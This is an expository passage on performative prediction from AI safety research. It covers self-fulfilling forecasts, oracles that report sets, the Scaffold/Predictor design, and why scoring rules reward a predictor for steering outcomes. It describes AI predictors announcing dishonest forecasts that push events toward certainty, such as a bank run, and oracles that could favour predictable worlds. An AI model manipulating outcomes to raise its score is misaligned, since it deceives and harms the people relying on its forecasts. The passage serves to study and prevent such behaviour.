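Requiring f(C) to lie in C, so that the reported set includes the true probability, is too weak. For the bank, the sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this requirement but have no number in common, so there is no smallest qualifying set to use as the standard answer. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always qualifies, but it is useless. The requirement also doesn't account for how readers use a set. Without instructions to the contrary, someone told "10% to 40%" may decide to plan on 10% to 15%.

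Heitzig therefore requires *strong self-consistency*:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

Here C′ stands for any narrower reading of C, including C itself and the empty set. The equation guarantees that the resulting probability is in the report, whichever part of the report people adopt and act on. It also guarantees that every number in the report would result from some reading of it, so the oracle can't include irrelevant numbers. But the result may fall outside the part a reader adopts. A reader who narrows "10% to 40%" to exactly 40% may bring about a 31% chance, which is in the report but isn't what she planned on.

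Every strongly self-consistent report contains the baseline, which is the probability with no forecast, because the empty set is a subset of every set. So the report {0.1} is not strongly self-consistent for the bank unless the baseline chance of a run is 10%.

#### Why there is always a smallest answer

Many sets may satisfy the equation, and the oracle reports the smallest. A smallest set exists by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which applies to operations whose output never loses elements when their input gains some. Here the operation takes a set C and collects the reactions to all its subsets. Adding elements to C keeps its existing subsets, so the operation still collects all the earlier reactions.

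Some sets of probabilities contain the reactions to all their own subsets. The set of all probabilities is one example. Let L be the set of numbers that all such sets share. Any subset of L is also a subset of each of these sets, so the reaction to it lies in each of them and therefore in L. This makes L the smallest such set. If L contained a number that was not the reaction to any of its subsets, removing that number would leave a smaller set of the same kind, which is impossible. So L satisfies the equation exactly, and every other solution contains it.

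This argument does not require f to be continuous, so it covers cases in which no single number is correct. In the Covid-19 example from the previous section, suppose policy makers impose distancing whenever the report includes a number above 50%. With no report, they do nothing and the wave comes, so the baseline is 1 and the answer must contain 1. If the report is {1}, they impose distancing, which prevents the wave, so the answer must also contain 0. The subsets of {0, 1} produce no other numbers, so the smallest answer is {0, 1}. It is correct because policy makers who see it impose distancing and the probability falls to 0. But they learn from it only that the wave will certainly come or certainly won't.

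If f doesn't depend on the report at all, the smallest answer is a single number, the ordinary forecast.

#### The startup example

Heitzig's main example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also see the answer, and a confident answer brings in money and effort. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true. The curve has the same shape as the bank's, with 10% and 90% stable and 80% as the border between them. The baseline is 40%.

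He also has to specify how people react to a set. In his model they respond to the midpoint of its range, but a wide range unsettles them and pulls the outcome back towards 40%. He builds the answer up from the baseline and finds that the least set consists of everything from 10% to about 26%, plus some isolated points between there and 40%. It contains the pessimistic fixed point but neither of the optimistic ones, because the baseline is below the 80% border and the reactions move downwards, never reaching the higher numbers.

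Heitzig offers an *even-handed* variant for anyone who finds this lopsided, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every individual forecast that would come true. For the startup, that set is the whole range from 10% to 90%. He describes choosing between the two versions as a real modelling decision between saying as little as possible and treating all the equilibria alike.

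The decision affects the founder because it changes the startup's chance of success. By Heitzig's formula, that chance is about 41% if the oracle announces "10% to 90%", and about 22% if it announces the least set, whose range is 10% to 40%. An oracle that knows f could work out either figure, but if it announced only "41%", the chance would fall to about 32%.

#### From the baseline to an equilibrium

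An answer with isolated points is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers oracles that may report only intervals. He proves that, under two conditions, the least interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point reached by starting at the baseline and correcting repeatedly. The reaction to single numbers must be continuous and never fall as the number rises, and the reaction to a range must stay within the span of reactions to the individual numbers in it. The startup model violates the second condition.

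The interval has to contain the baseline, the reaction to the baseline, the reaction to that number, and so on. These numbers approach the fixed point, and together with everything between them they fill the interval. The two conditions ensure that the outcome stays inside the interval however people read it.

Between 10% and 90% the bank's curve is continuous and rising. If depositors also meet the condition on ranges, the newspaper's report depends on the chance of a run without any forecast:

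- baseline 30%: "10% to 30%"
- baseline 59%: "10% to 59%"
- baseline 61%: "61% to 90%"

Heitzig thinks it is right to leave out the other equilibria, since someone who starts at the baseline won't reach them. But the implications of the last two reports hardly overlap, although the banks they describe differ by only two points. An error of that size in estimating the baseline could change the report from mild concern to near-panic. The baseline may also be hard to define. If last month's newspaper frightened depositors, their fear is part of this month's "no information" state.

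The oracle also needs f for reports it never makes. With probabilities rounded to whole percentages, there are 5,151 possible intervals and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible sets. Heitzig suggests training a network to predict the outcome for each hypothetical report and using a separate search to find the smallest consistent one. The network is graded only on accuracy, so it isn't rewarded for which report the search chooses. But only the report people see has an outcome to grade against, and he lists estimating f for the others as an open question. When his theorem applies, the oracle needs only the reactions to single numbers, but checking whether it applies requires some knowledge of how people react to ranges.

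Another difficulty is that f(C′) describes what happens when the whole public treats C′ as the report. Depositors who read "10% to 59%" may each settle on a different part of that range, and strong self-consistency doesn't guarantee that the resulting chance of a run will then lie within it.

### Choosing by written criteria

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, accept that someone has to choose among the forecasts, and try to make that choice visible. In their design, a Predictor estimates probabilities from a fixed body of data, and a program around it, the Scaffold, decides what to publish. The Predictor's training never rewards it for the effects of its published answers.

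Before the Scaffold publishes a number, it uses the Predictor to check that the number is a fixed point, treating publication as an intervention. If several numbers pass, the Scaffold has to choose among them by explicit criteria that people have audited. Bengio and colleagues allow measures of calibration and of how close a number is to being a fixed point, as well as a preference for the candidate with the lower predicted probability of harm. In the bank example, all three candidates are exact fixed points, so closeness to a fixed point can't separate them. If the designers have named a bank run as the harm to avoid, the Scaffold publishes 10%.

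When no number passes, the Scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. In the Covid-19 example that is 50%, so policy makers do nothing and the wave comes. A forecast of 51% would be only one point less accurate and would prevent the wave, so a designer who cared about harm would probably not choose by closeness alone.

The Scaffold can also withhold a forecast. It does so if publishing would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold compared with not publishing, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the chance of a run is 5% with no forecast. Publishing 10% would raise the log-odds by about 0.75, so with a threshold of 0.5 the newspaper prints nothing, even though 10% is the best of the three correct forecasts. If the chance were 30% with no forecast, publishing 10% would lower the risk, so the newspaper would print it. This procedure assumes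 that silence is the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding an answer is itself risky need a separate analysis. A bank whose depositors expect a weekly figure could be one such case.

### Whether the choice can be neutral

Heitzig presents his rule as a complement to this design. It could serve as the Scaffold's written criterion, although the Scaffold publishes one number and his oracle reports a set. The two proposals still differ on what the criterion may contain. Heitzig wants to remove the discretion to choose an answer because it serves some outside objective. Bengio and colleagues worry about a hidden preference inside the Predictor, but accept an explicit preference for less harm in the Scaffold.

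Heitzig's rule takes the choice away from the oracle when it answers. It also treats high and low probabilities alike, so asking about the bank surviving instead of failing gives the same answer, with each percentage subtracted from 100. But people still have to choose between the least set and the even-handed one, and between intervals and arbitrary sets, and in the startup example they can predict which choice is better for the founder. The rule also favours whatever would have happened anyway. If the baseline for the bank is 65%, the newspaper reports "65% to 90%", and under the theorem's conditions a run then has at least a 66% chance. The report's authors know they could instead have published a true forecast of 10%, so it is hard to call their report neutral.

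The case for Heitzig's rule has to be that it is risky to let the system's own judgements of harm decide. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, the harm estimates come from the Predictor, so a Predictor with a hidden preference could exaggerate the harm from any forecast it wanted to suppress. They argue that their training method makes such a Predictor unlikely. But Heitzig's oracle also relies on a network's estimates, and fixing the rule in advance doesn't protect either design against dishonest inputs. A network that reported the bank's baseline as 61% when it was 59% would reverse the oracle's answer without breaking any rule.

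If a preference for less harm is written down, people can at least object to it. Bengio and colleagues say that humans have to define the harmful event, that this is a very difficult moral decision, and that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is enough for their purposes because it affects only what the Scaffold publishes. In the bank example, if the bank is insolvent, defining the harm as "a run on this bank" could favour a different forecast from defining it as "depositors lose their savings". A regulator who reads the criterion can see which definition the designers chose.

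Auditors can't tell from reading the criterion whether the Scaffold applied it correctly. They again face the problem that King and Mertens describe. If the newspaper publishes 10% and no run follows, the record doesn't show whether 90% would also have come true. Auditors would have to check the estimated reaction function. The most direct test is to publish different forecasts about similar banks and compare the results, but if the estimates are right, most of the banks given a 90% forecast will suffer runs.

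## What a predictor rewarded for accuracy will announce

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who can affect the outcome can raise her expected score either by bringing her number closer to the true probability or by pushing the true probability towards 0 or 1, where forecasting is easier. The second method can raise her expected score even if it makes her forecast wrong.

Suppose that when a predictor announces a probability p of a run on a bank, the actual probability becomes f(p) = 0.6 + 0.4(p − 0.6). The only forecast that matches the resulting probability is 60%, which has an expected quadratic score of 0.52. Having announced 60%, the predictor scores 0.68 if there is a run and 0.28 if there isn't, so she now has a stake of 0.40 in a run.

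Suppose she announces 61% instead. The chance of a run rises by 0.4 of a percentage point, which adds about 0.0016 to her expected reward. Her forecast is now wrong by 0.6 of a point, which subtracts 2 × 0.006², or about 0.00007. This penalty grows with the square of the error, so it is tiny for small errors and rises faster as the error grows. In the table, the third column is an honest forecaster's expected reward at the resulting probability, and the fourth is the penalty for misstating that probability.

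| Announcement | Resulting chance of a run | Honest score at that chance | Cost of the error | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.539 | 0.007 | 0.532 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.565 | 0.029 | 0.536 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.597 | 0.065 | 0.532 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.635 | 0.115 | 0.520 |

Announcing 80% gives her the highest expected score once the announcement's effect on the outcome is counted, although the chance of a run is then only 68%. This forecast is called *performatively optimal*. If she announces that a run is certain, her expected score is the same as if she told the truth.

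The predictor can also do best by understating a risk. Suppose that when a traffic service announces a probability p of a jam, the actual probability becomes f(p) = 0.6 − 0.4(p − 0.6), because drivers stay away when they expect a jam. The honest forecast is again 60%, but the one with the best expected score is about 57.8%, which draws in enough drivers to raise the chance of a jam to 60.9%.

The curved bank of the previous section, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are correct, shows how much this can matter to depositors. The 10% and 90% forecasts each earn 0.82. If the newspaper announces 100%, a run follows with probability 0.946, and the expected score is 2 × 0.946 − 1 = 0.892. The best low announcement is about 3%, which leads to an 8.2% chance of a run and earns about 0.844. The highest-scoring announcement is therefore a dishonest one that probably destroys the bank. It scores highest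 only because the curve happens to end closer to certainty at the top (5.4 points away) than at the bottom (8.1 points away).

### The general condition

The same trade-off appears under every strictly proper scoring rule. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the probability is p. For the quadratic score, G(p) = p² + (1 − p)², a curve with its lowest point at 50%. If she announces p when the probability is q, her expected score is an average of two payments with weights q and 1 − q, so its graph against q is a straight line. The line meets the curve G at q = p. It can't rise above the curve anywhere, because honesty earns the most, so it is the tangent to the curve at p:

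S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p)

Here g(p) is the slope of G at p. It is also the forecaster's stake, the difference between what she receives if the event happens and what she receives if it doesn't. To find the best announcement, replace q with f(p) and differentiate with respect to p:

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p)

The first term is the reward for moving towards the truth. The second is the reward for influence: how far the probability moves, multiplied by her stake in it. At a best announcement strictly between 0 and 1 the two terms cancel, which gives

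p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p)

For the quadratic score, the right-hand side is f′(p)(p − 0.5). In the first example this is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which matches the error of 0.80 − 0.68.

If the best announcement is also a fixed point, the left-hand side is zero. Then either f′(p) = 0, and small changes in the announcement have no influence, or g(p) = 0, and she has no stake in the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the probability is zero that a best announcement strictly between 0 and 1 is also a fixed point. Chan studied the problem earlier in *Scoring rules for performative binary prediction* (2022), but only for yes-or-no forecasts and particular forms of f.

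Under the quadratic score the stake is zero at 50%, but even there the honest announcement may not score highest. Suppose f has a fixed point at 50% and a constant slope of 0.6. Announcing 50% gives an expected score of 0.50, while announcing 100% raises the chance of a run to 80% and gives 0.60. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every strictly proper scoring rule and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function that has only that fixed point but gives a different announcement a higher expected score. Their function has a slope just below 1, so almost any announcement is nearly accurate, and a more extreme one can then score higher than the correct one.

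### How large the errors can be

The condition also limits the error. At the best announcement,

|p − f(p)| ≤ influence × steepness / curvature

where influence is the size of f′(p), steepness is the size of g(p), and curvature is g′(p), the rate at which the slope of G changes. The limit also holds for announcements of 0 and 1. Under the quadratic score it is never more than half the influence, so a forecaster who moves the outcome by 0.4 points for each point she announces will be wrong by at most 20 points. She reaches that limit if the honest forecast is two thirds: she announces 100%, and the chance of a run is 80%.

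The logarithmic score puts a tighter limit on the error, about 0.22 times the influence. It also gives a forecaster an infinite penalty for calling something certain that then fails to happen, so she won't announce 100% unless she can make it true. In the first example, she would announce about 73% under this score and the chance of a run would be 65%, so her error would be 8 points instead of 12. Developers train language models on this score, so the smaller error is useful, but the score still doesn't make her forecast honest.

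A predictor can make a small error and still be far from the honest forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a function that gives the event's chance for each forecast she might announce. The chance is 80% for announcements of 80% or more, and falls with a slope of 0.97 below that. Only a forecast of 80% matches the resulting chance, and it earns a score of 0.68. If she announces 0%, the chance drops to 2.4% and she earns 0.952. Her error is 2.4 points, but she is 80 points from the only honest forecast. If the event is a bank run, her dishonest forecast helps depositors. But the score doesn't depend on their interests, so in another case it can reward a forecast that causes a run.

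#### The simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated the best announcements numerically. For yes-or-no events, they used straight-line reaction functions with slopes from 0 to 1 and varied the fixed point. The worst errors matched the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5 under both scores. Above 0.5, the worst error under the quadratic score shrinks as the slope rises, because the forecaster is already announcing 0 or 1 and the reaction function is close to making every announcement come true. Errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. Even weak influence can produce errors of this size. With a slope of 0.25 and an honest forecast of 70%, the best announcement is 80% and the true probability is 72.5%.

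For events with five possible outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions and dropped 52 because the calculation took more than two minutes. They measured error as the square root of the summed squared differences between announced and true probabilities. The average error was 0.100, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138, equivalent to moving about 10 points. The theoretical limit exceeded the actual error by 0.40 on average. Errors tended to be larger when the forecast had more influence (a correlation of 0.31), and were more strongly correlated with the fixed point's distance from equal odds (0.41).

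These numbers describe the effects of a given amount of influence, but they aren't evidence of how much influence real forecasts have. In the five-outcome simulations, calling one outcome certain instead of another produces an unrelated set of probabilities, which is far more influence than most forecasters could expect to have.

### Changing the scoring rule

Since the error depends on the ratio of steepness to curvature, one could look for a rule that makes this ratio small everywhere. For yes-or-no events such rules exist. One is

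S(p, q) = e^(Kp) × (1/K + q − p)

This scoring rule is strictly proper for every positive K, and its ratio of steepness to curvature is always 1/K, so the error at the best announcement is f′(p)/K. With K = 40, the forecaster in the first example announces 61.7%, and the chance of a run is 60.7%. A designer who knows some upper limit on her influence can make the error as small as they like by choosing a larger K.

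The drawback of this rule is that the penalty for a misreport of a given size is proportional to e^(Kp), so the stakes vary enormously. With K = 40, if a small exaggeration costs one cent when the true probability is 10%, the same exaggeration costs about 790 billion dollars when it is 90%. An AI system trained on such a rule might learn to forecast high probabilities very well and low ones badly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that keeps errors small has uneven stakes, even between probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. The ratio of the largest stakes to the smallest grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

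Under such a rule, the forecaster also prefers some fixed points to others. With K = 100, she would tell the curved bank's depositors that the chance of a run is 91.5%, and it would be 90.9%. If the designer reverses the rule, so that it applies to the chance of no run, she announces a 9.4% chance of a run, and the actual chance is 9.8%. Both forecasts are nearly honest, and the designer chooses between them, perhaps without noticing, by deciding which outcome to call the event.

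For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the errors arbitrarily small. With two outcomes a forecaster can only raise or lower one number, but with three she can also shift probability among the outcomes without changing the honest score G. Every rule has a stretch of forecasts with equal G along which the direction of steepest increase in G hardly changes. A misreport along that stretch loses little score compared with what she gains if the true probabilities move toward higher G. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a reaction function under which such a misreport moves them that way. Making G steeper doesn't help, because it raises the gain along with the loss.

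The theorem rules out fixing the problem entirely by redesigning the payment. But it doesn't show that a good rule for three outcomes would perform badly in practice, because the error their proof guarantees is small, about 0.013 times the influence when the influence is slight.

### Training methods that lead to fixed points

In every case so far, the forecaster compared announcements by what each would earn after the public had reacted to it. Suppose instead that she takes the outcomes of her last forecast, p, as given and asks which announcement would have scored best on them. Under a strictly proper rule, that is always f(p), the frequency with which the event happened. She therefore has a reason to change her forecast unless f(p) = p. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures rest on this comparison.

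The simplest is retraining on the last round's data, which is the repeated correction described earlier.

Gradient training adjusts the announcement in small steps, following the slope of the expected score. That slope has two terms, one for truth and one for influence. Blocking the gradient through f means treating f(p) as a constant when calculating the slope, which removes the influence term. In the first example, at an announcement of 80%, the truth term is 4 × (0.68 − 0.80) = −0.48 and the influence term is 0.4 × 1.2 = +0.48. These cancel, so the forecaster stays at 80%. With only the truth term, her announcement falls until it reaches 60%.

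A developer may block the gradient without meaning to. Suppose a system announces a forecast, and the developer records the outcome and then adjusts the system so that its forecast would have scored better on that outcome. This calculation holds the outcome fixed, so it leaves out the forecast's effect on it. On average, the adjustment follows only the truth term.

If the system instead learns by trial and error, trying various announcements and repeating those that scored well, each announcement is scored on the outcomes it caused. The system then learns to announce 80% for the first bank and 100% for the curved one. The same happens if the developer blocks the gradient within each training run but then compares many versions of the training program and keeps the one whose forecasts scored best over a whole trial. This selection restores the reward for influence that blocking the gradient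 removed.

No-regret learning can go either way, depending on the definition of regret. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the forecaster with a rival who knows her forecasts, and who is scored on the outcomes those forecasts produced. The best rival always announces f(p), so the forecaster's average regret goes to zero only if her errors do. Other researchers score the rival on the outcomes that the rival's own forecasts would have caused. The two definitions disagree about the first bank:

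| Announcement | Regret per round on the outcomes that occurred | Regret per round on the outcomes a rival would have caused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (honest) | 0 | 0.016 |
| 80% (performatively optimal) | 0.029 | 0 |

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay one dollar if the event happens, and the price serves as the public forecast. At a price of 80 cents, the first bank has a 68% chance of a run, so a trader expects to gain 12 cents on each contract she sells. If she is one of many, her sales hardly change the price, so she can take the 68% as given. Selling continues until the price is near 60 cents. A trader who dominates the market has a reason to keep the price up, because a higher price makes a run more likely and the contracts she still holds more valuable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that equilibrium prices are close to fixed points if each trader's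 weight in the market is small.

These methods remove the reward for using the forecast's influence, but not the influence itself. Their guarantees also have conditions. For gradient training, Oesterheld and colleagues prove convergence only from nearby starting points and when the public's reaction is weak enough.

### What a system learns from data it did not influence

Developers often train a forecasting system on historical records before letting anyone read its forecasts. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, two of Oesterheld's co-authors, consider this case in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. They worry that the training data contain no examples in which the system's own forecast affected the outcome, so accuracy on the data doesn't determine what the system will do once its forecasts can affect outcomes.

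The curved bank shows the problem. Suppose that without any forecast the chance of a run is 30%. In an archive of cases where nobody saw the system's answers, the chance is 30% whatever the system says. So 30% is the chance without a forecast, the only fixed point, and the best-scoring announcement, all at once. Three systems that had learned to calculate these three different things would get identical scores in training. Once the newspaper prints their answers, they differ:

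| What the system learned to find | Announcement | Chance of a run afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chance of a run if it says nothing | 30% | 24.6% |
| A number that stays correct when printed | 10%, 60% or 90% | 10%, 60% or 90%, as announced |
| The number with the highest expected score | 100% | 94.6% |

Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle *consequence-aware* if it considers the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict, and *consequence-blind* if it doesn't. They consider a blind oracle ideal for safety. A consequence-aware one has an incentive to make the world more predictable, and they point out that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead. But they think full blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to train for it.

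A blind oracle can also have a good model of the world. It may know that a newspaper publishes a certain computer's forecasts without realising that it is that computer. To predict depositors' behaviour, it then has to predict what the computer will forecast, which depends on what the computer predicts about its own forecast, and so on. The oracle may reach a fixed point this way without having chosen it for any purpose. One could stop the regress by having the oracle assume that the computer's forecasts come from some simpler forecaster. This gives a single answer, but one that is slightly wrong about the real world, and someone has to choose the simpler forecaster.

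The data may also leave open whether the system considers its scores on later questions. Suppose the newspaper asks every week whether the bank is still open. A forecast that closes the bank this week might score badly now, but it makes every later question easy. A *myopic* oracle considers only the score of its present forecast, so it has no incentive to make later questions easier. Hudson and Treutlein think it is at least plausible that many training procedures produce myopic oracles by default, particularly if forecasts in training never affect later questions, but they know of no way to guarantee it.

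### Training with no signal from consequences

Bengio and colleagues propose a Predictor whose training, which they call *consequence-invariant*, addresses both the reward for influence and the gap in the data. The developers train the Predictor on fixed data towards a single target, the probabilities that a prior and those data imply by Bayes' rule. The objective, the updates and the choice among saved versions of the model must not reward or penalise the Predictor for the effects of its published answers. The developers may record those effects, but only as ordinary observations for a later training run.

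This leaves no way for the influence term to enter. Bengio and colleagues also rule out using results from deployment to choose among saved versions or to select future Predictors, which prevents the same effect from arising through selection. This restraint is unusual, because people normally judge a forecaster by her record. But an editor who tried several systems on banks like the curved one and kept the one with the best scores would keep the one that announced that a run was certain.

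They deal with the gap in the data by requiring the Predictor to answer questions that specify the announcement, such as "What is the chance of a run if the newspaper is made to print 30%?" That question has one answer, 24.6% for the curved bank, whereas "What is the chance of a run?" is ambiguous when the answer affects the chance. Answering such questions amounts to estimating f one announcement at a time. The separate program they call the Scaffold then looks for a number that stays correct when announced. To teach the Predictor what these questions mean, they suggest adding to its data examples generated from causal models and the results of small artificial cases in which a forecast does affect the outcome. It would have to be tested whether a system that had learned from artificial cases would judge depositors correctly.

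A Predictor with no reward for influence might still come out of training with a harmful tendency by accident. Against this, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound:

probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

A Predictor is dangerous if its answers would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set threshold even with the Scaffold's safety check in place. R is the largest share of randomly drawn, untrained Predictors that are dangerous at any one level of training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous at every level of loss, and training multiplied that share by at most a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

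Those two numbers are invented, and the strength of the result depends on the real ones. The theorem assumes a limit on C. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because training contains no signal towards harm, so any concentration on dangerous Predictors would have to come from accidental correlations. They argue that R is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors, or very large ones, which a random Predictor would almost never make.

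The argument also assumes, without proof, that nobody selected the data or designed the prior to steer the Predictor's answers towards some result. It assumes that the developers can reliably label each record as an observed fact or as something a person claimed. The paper specifies what this labelling must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. The Predictor must come close to its target, which the paper argues for only in the limit of large amounts of computing power. The paper also acknowledges that a network could hold beliefs that it never puts into words, so its stated reasons might not reveal everything that drives its answers.

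The argument does not cover misuse, interactions between several Predictors, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Such mistakes matter for the bank because a single wrong number can cause a run, without any coordination between errors. A Predictor trained in this way has no incentive to announce 100%, but it could still misjudge how depositors will react and publish a forecast that starts a run.

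## Predictors that take their own answers and beliefs into account

A predictor can be mistaken about its own announcement even if nobody else reads it. In an invented example, half of all firms are sound and half are unsound. A new venture succeeds with probability 0.8 if the firm is sound and 0.2 if it isn't. Human forecasters who had seen the books wrote "success" for 90% of the sound firms and 10% of the unsound ones. A developer trains a predictor to imitate these reports without giving it the books. It can only copy the overall rate of "success" reports, so it writes "success" for each new firm with probability 0.5.

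Suppose the predictor has written "success" and must now estimate the venture's probability of success. In its training data, 90% of the firms with that word in the report were sound. If it conditions on the word, it gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. But the coin toss carried no information about the firm. If it treats the word as an intervention, the firm is still as likely to be sound as unsound, and the probability stays at 0.5.

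The mistake also compounds. If the developer asks for a second opinion, the predictor that conditions on its first answer writes "success" again with probability 0.82. After two such answers, although it still hasn't seen the books, it assigns a probability of almost 99% to the firm being sound.

### Self-generated evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error a self-delusion. In its smallest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. An imitator without her knowledge picks a box at random. If it conditions on its own choice, it becomes certain that its box holds the prize, whichever one it picked.

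The correction deletes one factor from Bayes' rule. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action taken, and o what the predictor observes afterwards. A predictor that conditions on everything multiplies its prior for each θ by P(a | θ), the chance that an expert who knew θ would have done a, and then by P(o | θ, a). Including P(a | θ) is correct if the expert chose the action. If the predictor chose it without knowing θ, the action is not evidence about θ, and P(a | θ) should be dropped.

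Ortega and colleagues tested the difference on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. That loss is three times as likely if another arm is the best than if arm 3 is. But the expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best, and an imitator that conditions on its own pull treats the pull as evidence too. Together, the pull and the loss double the odds that arm 3 is the best rather than any other given arm (6 × 1/3 = 2), so each loss makes the imitator more confident that the arm it pulled is the best.

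In one run of twenty rounds, such an imitator pulled the same bad arm nineteen times and won only five times. It settled on the best arm in one of three runs, while an imitator that treated its pulls as interventions did so in all three. Three runs are only an illustration, but the first imitator can get stuck because of the factor of 2.

The same error can create false fixed points. Suppose the informed forecasters announced 80% for every sound firm and 20% for every unsound one. An uninformed predictor looks for a number that stays correct once announced. If it conditions on its announcement, it finds that firms given 80% succeed 80% of the time and firms given 20% succeed 20% of the time, so both numbers seem correct. It has no data on 50%, because no forecaster announced it. But the announcement has no effect on the firm, and 50% is the only correct answer. Heitzig therefore specifies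 that his reaction function must describe what happens when the report is set, if the oracle models what causes its own reports, such as its parameters. If a separate program supplies the hypothetical reports, he notes, conditioning and intervening give the same result.

Ortega and colleagues conclude that one can't learn from one's own actions, only from their effects. This assumes the predictor still has the information it acted on. A forecaster who saw the books last month and has since forgotten what they showed should treat a note in her own handwriting that reads "success" as evidence, because the books influenced what she wrote.

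#### Training the error away

A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe a model that lacks information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In human writing, a name in that position usually comes from someone who knew who wrote the paper, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence and base further claims on it. A larger model trained on more text of the same kind could make the same mistake, because it would still correctly predict how names and facts go together in human writing.

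Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called *counterfactual teaching*. The predictor assigns probabilities to what an expert would do and draws its own action from them. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then shows what she would have done in its place, and the training penalises the predictor according to the probability it gave her action. The sequence continues from the predictor's action, not the expert's. Since the predictor drew that action without knowing the hidden fact, it learns that its own past actions are not evidence about that fact.

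This requires an expert who is present throughout training. With recordings, the method stops working as soon as the predictor writes "failure" where the recorded forecaster wrote "success", because the record doesn't show what she would have written next. Switching to another record that begins with "failure" doesn't help, since that firm may have been unsound. More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this either. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings as an open problem.

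Douglas and colleagues found that retraining the model on its own actions and their results removes the need for the expert. This is consistent with a warning from Ortega and colleagues that a model retrained on web text it wrote itself will only confirm its delusions, because that text comes without the real outcomes. If the developer adds thousands of the predictor's reports to the training data but leaves out what happened to the firms, nothing corrects the figure of 0.74. If the developer includes the outcomes, half the firms the predictor called successes are recorded as successes in the new data. The figure then falls to 0.62 in an equal mixture of human and machine reports, and it approaches 0.5 as the machine's share grows.

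A predictor that is given the author of each report can do better than this average, since it can use 0.74 for the informed humans and 0.5 for itself. Bengio and colleagues want training data to be labeled with each claim's source and date, which would give the predictor this information.

#### Mistaken expectations about oneself

Douglas and colleagues also describe an error that a predictor can make about its own future. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins, a heart on the first turn wins with probability 1/2 whatever the player chooses next, and every other sequence loses. A model learns from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart.

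A developer then has the model play by choosing whatever a winner would probably have chosen. It starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always win if it started with a diamond. Every winner who started with a diamond chose diamonds on the next two turns, so the model would too. Its predictions are accurate for random players but not for its own play, because it treats a first diamond as evidence that a random player is choosing the cards.

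Retraining the model on its own games fixes this too. In the first round, it starts with a diamond one third of the time and always wins, and starts with a heart two thirds of the time and wins half of those games. Half of its winning games therefore start with a diamond. If the developer repeats the process, that share rises to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9. Douglas and colleagues prove that, for a general class of decision problems, repeated retraining leads to the best policy in the limit. They also confirmed the pattern in small models trained on simple games.

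### Beliefs that affect their own truth

Some beliefs, even unannounced ones, change the facts they are about, unlike the predictor's beliefs about the firm and the box in the cases above. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves published a set of such cases as a test for *accuracy-first epistemology*, the view that accuracy is the basic good for beliefs and that the rules of rational belief hold because they serve it. The cases concern *credences*, degrees of belief between 0 and 1. A common measure of a credence's error is its squared distance from 1 if the proposition is true, or from 0 if it is false.

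One of her characters hopes for a promotion from an insecure boss who prefers staff who lack confidence. If her credence in being promoted is x, her chance is 1 − x. Only a credence of 1/2 matches the chance it produces, and it also has the lowest expected squared error. Another character is about to jump over a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence in success is x, his chance is also x, so every credence matches the chance it produces. His expected squared error is x(1 − x), which is zero when x is 0 or 1, so he is most accurate if he is certain he will fall or certain he will make it.

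In the hardest case, called Imps, Emily is in a garden and can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x. She needs a credence that there is a child in front of her and, for each of the ten, a credence that the child will come out.

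If she believes what she sees, x is 1, and each of the ten children comes out with probability 1/2. Her best credence in each is then 1/2, with an expected error of 0.25, so her total expected error is 2.5. If she manages to be certain that no child is in front of her, x is 0, and her error on that is 1. But all ten children then come out, and she can be certain of that in advance, so her total error is 1. No credence in between does better, because the total is 1 + 3x − 1.5x², which rises all the way from x = 0 to x = 1.

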